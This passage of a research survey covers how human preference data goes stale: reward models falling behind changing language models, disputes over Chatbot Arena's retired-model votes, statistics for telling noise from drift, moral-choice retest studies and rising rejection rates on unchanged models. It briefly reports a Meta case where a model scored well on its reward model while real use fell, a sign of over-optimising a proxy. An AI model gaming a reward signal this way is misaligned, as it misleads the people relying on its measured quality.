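| September 2024 | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The September reward model did little better than guessing on comparisons collected less than a month later. But the September comparisons themselves seem to have stayed valid. If judges' preferences had reversed since September, adding the later batches should have lowered the scores in the first column, and it didn't. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to the judges' instructions, which hardly changed. We can't tell from the table why the later batches were so different, since the language model and the users' conversations both changed between batches.

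Meta also tested the effect of fresh prompts by training two models from the same starting point, one with prompts from users of the latest version and one with prompts from users of earlier versions. Among people who used the product at all, use was 10.6 percent higher with the model trained on the fresh prompts. Another version showed the danger of relying too much on a reward model. One reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, but use fell by 2.9 percent. Meta now treats a win rate above 65 percent as a warning.

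Smaller projects collect data in rounds too. *FLOORA* (2026), which describes a language model for architectural design, reports that results generally improved as human feedback grew from 1,500 to 9,000 examples. The model was retrained between rounds, so the later examples came from better models, and the improvement could be due to fresher data, more data, or both.

New human comparisons are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do without them. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons, but weight each one by the probability that the current language model would produce both answers, divided by the probability that the original model would. If the current model is twice as likely as the original to write the winning answer and three times as likely to write the losing one, the comparison gets a weight of 6. This gives the old answers that are most like the new ones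 more influence on the reward model. In tests on summaries and chatbot answers, language models trained this way did better than those trained in the standard way.

Other methods use the language model's new answers but no new judges. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) retrains the reward model on comparisons between answers from the updated language model and its predecessor. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model from the answers the language model produces during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the language model's internal numbers.

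AI critics, which comment on another model's work, can also go out of date. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) found that a critic became less useful if it stayed the same while the other model improved. The paper suggests this happens because the model's mistakes change from crude to subtle, and it addresses the problem by training both together.

All of these methods help a reward model or critic keep up with a changing language model, but none of them can correct for a change in what people want. Ackermann and colleagues' derivation assumes that the judges' probability of choosing each answer is the same at both times, so that probability cancels out of the formula. The other methods don't collect new judgments from people.

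### The dispute over old leaderboard votes

When a leaderboard stops showing a model to visitors, the model keeps its old votes but gets no new ones. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues argue that this makes Chatbot Arena's rankings unreliable, because the questions visitors ask keep changing. For these models, they write, "historical pairwise comparisons cease to represent present-day performance." Arena's code listed 47 models as retired, and the researchers found another 205 that the site had almost stopped showing without saying so.

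Their simulation has four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90 percent of the time on the first task but only 20 percent of the time on the second. The first 1,000 contests mostly involve the first task, and the next 1,000 shift toward the second. They computed Bradley–Terry rankings twice, once with all four models kept throughout and once with D retired halfway. Retiring D produced a completely different order, with A and D too low and B and C too high.

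D's retirement helps B because, if D retires before the second task appears, B's record against it stays at 90 percent. With equal numbers of both tasks, B would beat D 55 percent of the time. Because the statistical model fits all the scores together, B's record against D also affects the scores of models that are still active.

The simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how large it is on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates, and few real models are likely to swap places so sharply between kinds of question. Separate leaderboards for languages such as Russian also remove part of the problem. But the retirements didn't affect all developers equally. About 88 percent of models with downloadable weights had been retired, compared with 80 percent of proprietary ones.

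Arena replied with a list of claims it considered false. For example, it said that open models made up 40.9 percent of the leaderboard, not 8.8 percent, and that testing many versions before release raised a model's score by only about 11 points. The list didn't include the argument about old votes, but Arena did promise to mark retired models clearly. It also pointed out that it constantly collects fresh votes, which it said quickly removes the advantage from testing many versions. But fresh votes can only update the scores of models that visitors still see.

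Singh and colleagues kept the finding about retired models in their slides for the NeurIPS conference later in 2025. In September 2025, Arena began to label some scores "preliminary" if they were based on votes cast before the model's public release. The label stays until enough new votes arrive, and Arena explained that scores may shift as prompts and votes change. So Arena accepts that votes can go out of date, at least for new models.

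### Asking the old questions again

The most direct way to test old comparisons is to repeat them. Show people the same items with the same instructions, and see whether they choose A as often as before. The number of answers needed in each period is roughly

n = 7.85 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the old and new probabilities of choosing A. The number 7.85 comes from two common standards. If nothing has changed, the test should raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time (5 percent significance), and if the change is real, the test should detect it 80 percent of the time (80 percent power). For a fall from 70 to 60 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 answers per period. A fall from 70 to 65 percent takes nearly 1,400, while a fall from 70 to 30 percent takes only about two dozen. If researchers already have 800 old answers, they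 need only about 240 new ones to detect the fall to 60 percent.

These numbers are for one pair and assume that every answer comes from a different person. Training datasets mostly have one answer per pair, so researchers would have to repeat many pairs and count how often the new answers match the old ones. They can't expect every answer to match, even if nobody's preferences have changed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. If a repeat after a year also gave 68 percent, that would not be evidence of drift, because random inconsistency alone could explain it.

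Repeating even one item can help show whether the judges have changed. In Zhang and colleagues' study, each researcher rated the same human-written idea in both rounds, along with ideas from an AI system. Between rounds, the team adjusted the system to fit the first ratings. Its new ideas were rated higher, but the gain disappeared after the team subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. That rating had risen by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. The judges may have become more generous, or the rise may have been chance, but in either case the study can't show that the system improved.

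Researchers can narrow down the cause of a change by choosing who answers and what they compare:

| Who answers now | What they compare | Changes that could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| The original judges | The original answers | Values, knowledge |
| Today's judges | The original answers | Values, knowledge, pool of judges |
| Today's judges | The original models' answers to today's questions | All of the above, and questions |
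| Today's judges | Today's models' answers to today's questions | All five |

If the original judges still choose A 70 percent of the time but today's judges choose it 50 percent of the time, the preference rate has probably changed because different people are judging. Having judges compare the original answers again can't show whether a reward model is out of date, because its mistakes are on new answers.

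To repeat a comparison later, researchers must plan ahead by saving the exact text of both answers, since a hosted model may no longer produce them, and keeping a way to contact the original judges. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the most widely used datasets lack the repeated items or dates needed to check whether people's answers are stable.

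## Telling a change of mind from noise

Even when researchers repeat a comparison, one reversed answer proves nothing. Suppose a judge picks A over B nine times in ten, and each answer is independent of the others. If a researcher asks twice, the judge picks A and then B with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and B and then A with the same probability. The two answers differ 18 percent of the time, although the judge hasn't changed at all. For a judge who picks A with probability p, the chance of a reversal is

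2p(1 − p)

The chance that a judge's two answers to the same comparison differ is zero if the judge always makes the same choice and 50 percent if the judge chooses at random. If every judge picked a favorite 80 percent of the time, their two answers would agree 68 percent of the time, which is the agreement *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports after three days.

Many reversals can reveal more, provided researchers know when they happened. Suppose a judge answers the same question twice in each of several sessions. If the answers are pure noise around a fixed preference, two answers from one session differ as often as two answers from sessions a week apart. Now suppose the probability of picking A moves from p₁ in one session to p₂ in a later one. The chance of a reversal between the sessions is p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). The average reversal rate within the two sessions is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1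 − p₂). Subtracting the average from the chance of a reversal between sessions leaves

(p₁ − p₂)²

Drift produces a gap between the two rates that noise does not, and the gap grows as the preference moves further from where it started. If a judge goes from picking A 90 percent of the time to picking it 10 percent of the time, two answers to the same comparison differ 18 percent of the time within a session and 82 percent of the time between a session before the change and one after it.

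Small changes are hard to detect because the change is squared. After a fall from 90 to 70 percent, the reversal rates are 30 percent within sessions and 34 percent between them. By the formula for repeating old questions, detecting that gap takes about 2,100 pairs of answers of each kind. Comparing 90 with 70 percent directly takes only about 60 answers per period. But if half the judges move toward A and half toward B, the direct comparison fails because the overall share stays the same, while the change would still be detectable from the reversals.

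### True preferences and slips

Psychologists who study gambling choices have turned this idea into a model. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, assumes that a judge truly prefers one item but gives the wrong answer with probability e, perhaps by misreading the question or pressing the wrong button. True preferences can change between sessions but not within a short one. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, make the same assumption. Every reversal within a session is then an error. Reversals occur at a rate of 2e(1 − e), so if judges reverse 18 percent of their repeated choices within a session, a researcher can infer that e is 10 percent.

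The model can distinguish between judges whose totals are identical. For example, one judge might toss a coin for every answer, while another prefers A in a random half of the sessions and B in the rest, but picks the other option by mistake 10 percent of the time. Both pick A half the time overall, but two answers from the same session differ 50 percent of the time for the first judge and 18 percent of the time for the second.

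Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, describes a way to look for gradual change in one person's answers. The method counts the answers that differ between each pair of rounds of the same questions, and checks whether the count rises with the distance between the rounds. It then shuffles each question's answers across rounds thousands of times to see how often chance alone gives an equally strong pattern. Among 18 people who had answered the same questions about gambles 20 times, reversals rose with distance for 15, and the correlation was statistically significant for six of the 18.

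Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Birnbaum's (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates*, objected that nobody knew how often the tests give false positives, and that the results didn't replicate within the same participant. Birnbaum replied that in their simulations a result at the 5 percent level came out at 4.7 percent, which hardly matters. He also found the pattern in a 2021 experiment, in which students answered 12 questions about gambles twice in each of 30 short sessions. Reversals rose with the distance between sessions for 21 of the 22 students he analyzed.

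One of those students gave matching answers to only 7 to 11 of the 12 questions in each of the first 21 sessions. In the last eight sessions, every pair of answers matched. The choices formed a cycle, but the student had apparently settled on a rule. All 30 sessions took place within two hours, so people can change how they choose within minutes. In a study with longer sessions, a change like this could happen partway through a session and look like noise.

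### Kidney decisions over two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues looked for instability in moral choices. Online workers chose which of two fictional patients should get a kidney, 60 times per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The researchers recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and analyzed the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Every session included the same six comparisons, which appeared twice per session in the larger study. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features to make the repeated comparisons harder to recognize.

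Three of the six comparisons in each study had an obvious answer. On these, participants gave their own most frequent answer about 99 percent of the time, a measure called response stability. The other three were meant to be controversial. One was between a patient of normal weight, who would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents, had waited five years and could work 10 hours a week afterwards, and an overweight patient, who would gain 20 years, had one dependent, had waited seven years and could work 30 hours. Participants chose the first patient 63 percent of the time, and their average stability was 86 percent.

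The abstract reports an average instability of 10 to 18 percent on controversial comparisons, but the paper's tables show 10 to 14 percent for the four comparisons that actually divided people. Only 5 of the 52 participants in the larger study answered each of the six repeated comparisons the same way every time.

These figures could arise without anyone changing their mind. For the comparison just described, the average stability and its spread imply that two answers from the same participant would differ about one time in five. That is close to the 18 percent rate for the unchanging judge who picks A nine times in ten.

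Response stability also does not depend on the order of the answers. Someone who picks A eight times and then B twice scores 80 percent, and so does someone whose two choices of B are scattered among the rest, although only the first pattern looks like a change of mind. Someone who answers by tossing a coin scores an average of 62 percent over ten answers and 66 percent over six, rather than 50 percent, because one option usually comes up more often by chance.

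Rushing doesn't seem to explain why participants wavered. On the controversial comparisons in the larger study, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice (on one comparison, for instance, 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1). They wavered more when a utility function fitted to their own answers gave the two patients similar scores (stability and the gap in scores had a correlation of 0.43). The Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern even if the scores never change.

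The number of differences between the patients mattered less. In one of the obvious comparisons, the patients also differed on five features, but four of the five favored the same patient, and stability was 99 percent. Conflict between the features seems to make a comparison hard. Birnbaum gives the example of someone torn between trips to Rome and Paris. That person would always choose Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone, but would be just as torn between Rome plus a dollar and Paris. How often people waver therefore depends on how hard the options are to compare, as well as on how close they are in value.

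Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, and checked how often the models predicted the same choice across all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person matched 80 percent of the time on average, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. For a simulated participant who always followed the same list of rules, the figure was 89 percent. The researchers took the shortfall from 89 to 80 percent as evidence that people change how they decide.

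But the simulated participant, unlike real ones, never made a slip. Noise in 60 answers is enough to make the fitted models differ even if the participant's preferences stay fixed. A fairer baseline would be a simulated participant with fixed preferences and a realistic rate of slips.

Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, used data from the same survey project to test whether a measure of participants' stability helps predict their choices. Adding the measure changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, which makes sense, since knowing that someone wavers isn't enough to predict which option they will choose.

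### Response stability and model stability

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with far more people. Of the 1,410 who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and 132 did so in all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and all five took a little over eight days. Each session had 60 comparisons of patients with eight features, including years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Six comparisons were repeated twice in every session.

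On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less so when the features were evenly split.

The researchers also measured model stability, which is how well the models fitted to two of a person's sessions agree about 10,000 random comparisons, after allowing for chance:

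model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree 80 percent of the time and would agree 50 percent of the time by chance, model stability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12. (The correlation is positive according to the paper's text, but the number and the plot are negative.) Steady noise would leave agreement the same however long the gap, so the fall is a sign of drift, but a weak one. Elapsed time accounts for between 1 and 2 percent of the variation in the ranking of model stability. People who left longer gaps between sessions may also have been less consistent to begin with. Sessions further apart usually had other sessions in between, so the effect of time is mixed with the effect of practice.

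Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with more features, then also shifted toward the most important one |
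| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with weights that moved a lot between sessions |

The two measures are strongly correlated (0.65), and noise alone would produce some of that correlation. Someone who wavers gives noisier answers, so the weights fitted to each session vary even if the person's priorities don't. The 153 people who were unstable on both measures may therefore include many who never changed their minds. The researchers report that these people's weights shifted more and more over the sessions, with a correlation of 0.74, but their measure adds up the changes from one session to the next, so it can never go down.

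The 49 people whose repeated answers were stable but whose models were not are better candidates for a real change of mind, because the difference between their models is harder to attribute to noise. Still, the groups were split at the median, so some people are in their group by chance.

### What instability does to predictions

Models predicted unstable people's answers less accurately. Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network for each participant on 80 percent of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. With a Bradley–Terry network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's pooled answers, the difference was 5 points, but it made more errors in every group.

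Noise alone could explain a difference like this. If a judge picks A 75 percent of the time, even someone who knows that probability exactly will mispredict about a quarter of the judge's answers.

A better test is whether predictions get worse with time. The researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on the sessions that followed, ten comparisons at a time. In three of four tests, errors for the people who were unstable on both measures rose significantly with the number of comparisons since training. In the fourth, which used networks trained on the second session, the rise just missed statistical significance.

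Steady noise would keep the error rate level, so these results are the study's best evidence of drift. The rise was small, roughly four percentage points between the 10th and the 240th comparison after the first session, according to a regression in the appendix (assuming it uses natural logarithms). Growing noise could also cause it. If participants got bored and answered more carelessly each time, a model of their earlier choices would predict their later choices less accurately even if their preferences stayed the same.

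### Fatigue, shortcuts and learning

Sessions in the larger kidney study took about 22 minutes on average, which is a long time to spend on 60 similar decisions. Tired participants might answer at random more often, or they might look only at the feature they care about most. This shortcut would make their answers more consistent, so greater consistency doesn't always mean people have thought harder.

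Both groups with stable answers came to rely more on one feature. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have been mentally tired, or may have been working out what mattered to them. Either explanation would produce the same choices. At the end of the study, participants who had finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. Those with stable answers tended to report being influenced by more features than their choices reflected. This is consistent with tired people taking a shortcut, although they may instead have misjudged what drove their choices.

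Studies of choices about money provide some evidence of learning. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people chose from the same menus five times without feedback and became more consistent. By the fifth time, the vast majority made at most one choice that didn't fit a consistent ranking. The paper suggests repeating questions to reduce measurement error, but warns that too many repetitions will tire people out.

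*Risky decision making* used pairs of gambles in which one option is plainly worse once you work through it. In one pair, the first gamble pays $96 with a 90 percent chance, $14 with 5 percent and $12 with 5 percent. The second pays $96 with an 85 percent chance, $90 with 5 percent and $12 with 10 percent. The first gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. Many undergraduates still chose the second, perhaps because it has two large prizes. Such choices became much less common as the study went on, whereas fatigue should have made mistakes more common.

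If judges learn in this way, their first answers are the least reliable, even when they are recent. Repeated questions may also cause the change they are meant to measure. Someone who compares two patients only once doesn't get the practice that changes a participant's answers by the fifth session.

### Preferences constructed on the spot

So far, noise has meant variation around a preference that the judge already has, but sometimes the judge may not have one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites Converse, who found in 1964 that on some political issues people gave almost random answers when asked the same question months apart. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. A different wording can change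 the answer by bringing different considerations to mind.

Many people choose a gamble with a likely, moderate prize over one with an unlikely, large prize, but then put a higher price on the second. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that this well-known pattern isn't enough to rule out a stored preference, because noise could also produce it. Suppose everyone truly prefers the safer gamble, but naming a price is harder than choosing, so people make more errors. Ninety percent might choose the safer gamble while only 60 percent name prices that favor it.

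Even under the strictest assumptions tested, only 20 percent of 323 earlier experiments fell outside the range of results that stable preferences could produce, after allowing for chance. A more powerful test, using other data in which the same people both made choices and named values, rejected stable preferences in about 80 percent of 84 sets of results. However, the differences had no consistent direction, and the test assumes that preferences and noise follow bell curves, so some of the rejections may be due to that assumption.

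*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) reproduces the classic reversals in experiments, then eliminates them by making the gambles easier to compare with prices. This suggests that people often have a preference but struggle to apply it when a comparison is hard. It fits the kidney studies, where people wavered most when the patients' features conflicted.

Ratings of AI answers show more extreme inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examined 44 cases in which a judge rated the same answer from the same model more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One judge rated an AI's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper classifies 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the judge had no real preference, and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a judge scored a neutral reply about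 whether a celebrity was a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

These counts don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases include only ratings that had already changed a lot. The classification also depends mainly on what the conversation was about, and a careless judge could produce the same scores. According to the paper, though, inconsistency persists even among people who pass attention checks. Wording also affected ratings in a separate dataset, where 17 percent of the ratings of equivalent but differently worded requests differed by more than 30 points.

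Strong preferences seem to be more stable than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, judges who had called one answer much better preferred it again three days later 74 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for those who had called it slightly better. With only 75 comparisons, that difference could easily be chance, but it is what you would expect if weak preferences are easier to reverse.

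### Data that could separate the explanations

The explanations predict different patterns, although some of them differ only in evidence that choices don't provide.

| Explanation | Pattern in repeated answers | What else would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise around a fixed preference | Equally many reversals within and between sessions | Reversals mostly on close or difficult comparisons |
| Fatigue | More reversals late in a session, fewer after a break | Quicker answers late in a session |
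| Shortcuts | Fewer reversals over time, with fewer features in use | Neglected features matter again after a rest |
| Learning | Fewer reversals over time | Participants stand by their later answers when they see both |
| Construction on the spot | Reversals when the wording or order changes | Steadier answers when the presentation stays the same |
| New values or knowledge | More reversals the longer the gap | Participants can explain what changed |

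Boerstler and colleagues, in their larger study, and Keswani and colleagues both asked each repeated comparison twice per session. The published stability scores combine reversals within a session with reversals between sessions, but researchers could use the existing data to compare the two. To separate the effect of time from that of practice, a new study could have one group answer only on days 1 and 14, and another group also answer every few days in between. If only the second group's answers changed, practice would be the more likely cause.

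Shortcuts and learning are harder to tell apart because both make choices simpler and more consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why someone changed, and recommend collecting people's reasons too. Whether an AI system should follow the change also depends on the reason for it.

Neither kidney study lasted more than about two weeks, so they can't show how much moral preferences change over years. The patients were hypothetical and the judges were members of the public with nothing at stake, so doctors or people waiting for a kidney might be more or less consistent. Most people who started the larger study didn't complete three valid sessions, and those who dropped out may have been less careful than those who stayed. Chatbot Arena's votes cover a much longer period, but its visitors judge new answers each time, and these tests need repeated comparisons.

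## How people's standards for AI answers have changed

Chatbot Arena kept pairing some of the same models for months, although visitors rarely see the same answer twice. Chen and colleagues used those pairs to test whether people's verdicts on unchanged models changed over time. From the log of about 1.8 million votes, they kept the 1,260,967 that visitors cast on pairs of unchanged models between May 2023 and August 2024.

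A model counted as unchanged if its developer published its weights as a single fixed version (73 models) or offered it under a dated name such as gpt-4-0314 (33 models). The researchers left out 23 names that could refer to different versions over time, such as gemini-pro. The models were anonymous, so their reputations couldn't influence the votes.

The analysis compares verdicts on each pair of models only with verdicts on the same pair at other times, so the arrival of better models doesn't directly affect the result. If the verdicts change, the cause must be the voters, their questions, or the website, including how it runs the models.

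### A threshold for acceptable answers

Chen and colleagues assume that each voter has a threshold r, the quality an answer must reach to be acceptable. If the answers have qualities q_A and q_B, the voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_A, q_B) < r

and otherwise votes for the better answer. (This simple version leaves out ties.) Suppose A's answer has a quality of 7 and B's has 5. A voter with a threshold of 6 chooses A, and a voter with a threshold of 8 rejects both. No threshold would make B win.

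Quality varies from one question to the next, so a higher threshold matters for how it changes the totals. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, treat "both are bad" as a third option with its own strength, like another item in a Bradley–Terry model. The table shows the effect of raising that strength from 0.57 to 1 when A has a strength of 2 and B has a strength of 1.

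| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 56% | 50% |
| B wins | 28% | 25% |
| Both are bad | 16% | 25% |
| A's share of the wins | 67% | 67% |

The extra rejections come from A and B in proportion to their wins, so the ranking stays the same.

But a higher threshold doesn't always work this way. Suppose A wins 45 of 60 votes on easy questions and 15 of 30 on hard ones, or 67 percent overall. If voters start to reject every answer to the hard questions, A's share rises to 75 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about which answer is better. Checking whether the ranking stays the same therefore requires real votes.

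### Rejections rose, but the stronger models kept winning

The table shows the average monthly change for the same pair of models, in percentage points.

| | May 2023 to August 2024 | 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One model wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of the wins | +0.13 | 0.00 |

On average, voters rejected both answers 17.1 percent of the time, so a rise of 1.71 points a month is large. Most pairs were on the site for only a few months, and the trend comes from many overlapping pairs. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose for all fourteen, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. The earlier and later votes were about five months apart on average.

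In 2024, the stronger model's share of the wins hardly changed, while rejections rose by about 14 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the total change in that share over those months is −1.9 to +1.9 points.

The evidence for stable relative verdicts covers only 2024. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell in the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onward it stayed 4.1 to 6.0 points below that level. The overall trend doesn't show this fall because 92 percent of the votes date from 2024. The fall may not mean much, since the early votes were few and covered a small set of models, but it is also what you would expect if voters became less able to tell the answers apart.

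Even when the stronger model's share of the wins stays the same, more rejections can also affect a leaderboard. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. In the example with strengths of 2 and 1, A's total falls from 64 to 62.5 percent, which cuts its lead from 100 points to 89 on the chess rating scale. A still ranks first, but its lead has shrunk only because voters are harder to please.

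### Returning voters and newcomers

Rejections could also have risen because critical voters gradually replaced enthusiastic ones, so the researchers followed the same voters over time. Among 24,508 voters seen over at least a month, rejections of the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. In a smaller group who judged the same pair more than a month apart, they rose by 2.30.

Later newcomers were harsher too. For each month later that someone arrived, their first recorded vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". They can't have learned to be harsher from earlier votes on the site, but they may have used better chatbots elsewhere.

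However, the log identifies voters by network address, so a "voter" may be a whole household or office, and one person may appear as several voters. Different students could be using a university's address each month. This weakens the evidence that individuals changed, and some newcomers may have been regular visitors on a new connection.

Chen and colleagues explain the results with adaptation-level theory, in which people judge things against a standard based on similar things they have experienced. As chatbots improve, the standard rises, and an unchanged chatbot seems worse. Seeing a strong model in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next, which fits a standard that changes slowly.

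Across all the site's votes, the effects of better models and higher standards roughly cancelled out. Voters rejected both answers 19.4 percent of the time at the start of the period and 20.6 percent at the end, even though a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023.

The theory is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The models on the site improved at a nearly constant rate, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data just as well. Voters may also have kept the same threshold but read more closely and noticed more mistakes.

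### Harder questions and changes to the website

Questions may have become harder, or the website may have changed how it ran or displayed the models. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis in 28 ways and found a rise every time. The table gives some of the results.

| Votes included or adjustment made | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged models | 1.71 |
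| Adjusted for language, difficulty and other features of the conversation | 1.57 |
| Easy English questions with a single answer from each model | 1.30 |
| Questions that recurred often | 1.61 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models whose answers stayed about the same length | 1.16 |
| Within the periods between major changes to the voting page | 2.61 |
| Within the periods between any changes to the page | 1.03 |
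| Without the final week | 1.56 |

The most serious alternative explanation is that the questions became harder. The log has labels for difficulty but not the text of the questions or answers, so two questions with the same labels may still differ a lot. Votes on recurring questions would be the best test, but there were too few of them for the rise to be statistically significant. To explain the whole trend, unrecorded features would have to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones under a common assumption about how far questions can explain votes, but only 2.7 times as much under a more generous one.

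Fradkin and colleagues give each question three scores based on its text. Voters are more willing to reject both answers when a question is one standard deviation higher on the first score, whatever the answers are like. As a rough estimate, this would raise rejections in the example above from 16 to about 18 percent. That is small compared with the rise in the log, although other features of questions could matter more.

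The website could also have run an unchanged model with different settings, such as a new limit on answer length, so the researchers looked separately at models whose answers stayed about the same length. This check is useful, but a new setting could make answers worse without changing their length.

Changes to the voting page seem a less likely cause. Rejections shifted up or down by an average of 1.6 points around the eleven major changes, but by the same amount around dates with no major change. They shifted much more in the last week of the log, when traffic surged, but the trend remains without that week.

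The evidence that voters became harder to please is fairly strong for this website and period. But its visitors chose to compare AI models and may have followed new releases more closely than most people. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether standards have kept rising.

### Correcting for higher standards

Rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. A company that tracked only its own model's rejections would probably have concluded that the model was getting worse.

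Chen and colleagues corrected for this by using other unchanged models as a reference. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15 percent of one model's comparisons in January and 22 percent in June. Over the same months, the rejection rate rises by 6 percentage points for pairs that don't include that model. Subtracting those 6 points leaves 16 percent for June, so only one point of the rise is specific to the model.

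For the 18 models, the correction cut the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Subtracting the same amount from every model works reasonably well because rejections rose at a similar rate for weak, average and strong pairs.

The correction removes any change that the models share, whatever the cause, including the effect of all voters starting to ask harder questions. The corrected figure is useful for finding out whether one model has got worse, but not whether people are satisfied. If users now need more from a chatbot, the uncorrected figure is the better measure of how often it fails them. Chen and colleagues recommend publishing both.

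The method also requires a website to keep showing some old models. Having new voters judge saved answers would be stricter, because it would also keep the questions the same. The researchers also suggest asking voters, for every comparison, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. Voters would still have to choose between two poor answers, so a higher threshold for acceptability couldn't change which comparisons produce a winner.

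### Do relative preferences change too?

On this evidence, a "both are bad" vote from 2023 doesn't mean the same as one from 2024, while a vote for one model over another seems to have kept its meaning better. But the stronger model's share of the wins is an average over many pairs, and it might not change even if voters came to prefer shorter answers. The stronger model would then win more often against wordier models and less often against more concise ones.

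Changes in taste like this should be easier to see in the effects of style. Some leaderboards extend the Bradley–Terry model with terms for the differences in length and formatting between two answers, and estimate a weight for each. A positive weight for length means the longer answer tends to win, after allowing for which models wrote the answers.

LMArena found these weights fairly stable in its votes from April to July 2025. The models' relative scores did move during those months, partly because of a new version of the website. It let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that were given the winning answer. Counting the votes from these longer conversations lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The Gemini models did better when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models, so at least some of the movement came from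 the earlier answers the models were responding to.

LMArena tied the scores from different periods to Mixtral, its usual reference model. If voters came to like Mixtral less compared with other models, every other model would appear to have improved.

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had visitors compare models that AI agents had trained, in two rounds of voting. The weight for length rose from 0.17 in the first round to 0.39 in the second, and the weight for bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero. These shifts may not reflect a change in taste, because the confidence intervals overlap and the agents had retrained their models between the rounds. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens (words or parts of words) to 508.

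The weight for lists was 0.29 in the first round and 0.22 in the second, compared with 0.03 in figures that Arena published in 2024. Sampling error in the newer votes can't easily explain such a large difference. People may have come to like lists more since 2024, but the voters and the models were also different. Many of the first-round voters may have been AI researchers, since part of that round took place at a conference on language models.

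A French government website, Compar:IA, has a longer record. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 of its votes and found that answers with more bold text tended to win. The result held when they repeatedly re-estimated the effect on random sets of weeks. But this doesn't test for drift, because an effect that steadily grew or shrank over the whole period could still be positive in nearly every random set. Estimating the effect separately for each month would be a better test.

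Fradkin and colleagues combined Arena votes from 2024 and 2025, but assumed that the spread of tastes was the same in both years. They found that people differ widely in how they feel about emoji, tables and links. Arena links few votes to the same person, and most of those linked votes come from one sitting, so they couldn't tell how much of this variation reflects lasting differences between people and how much comes from the same people wanting different things at different times.

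## Ranking methods that let scores change over time

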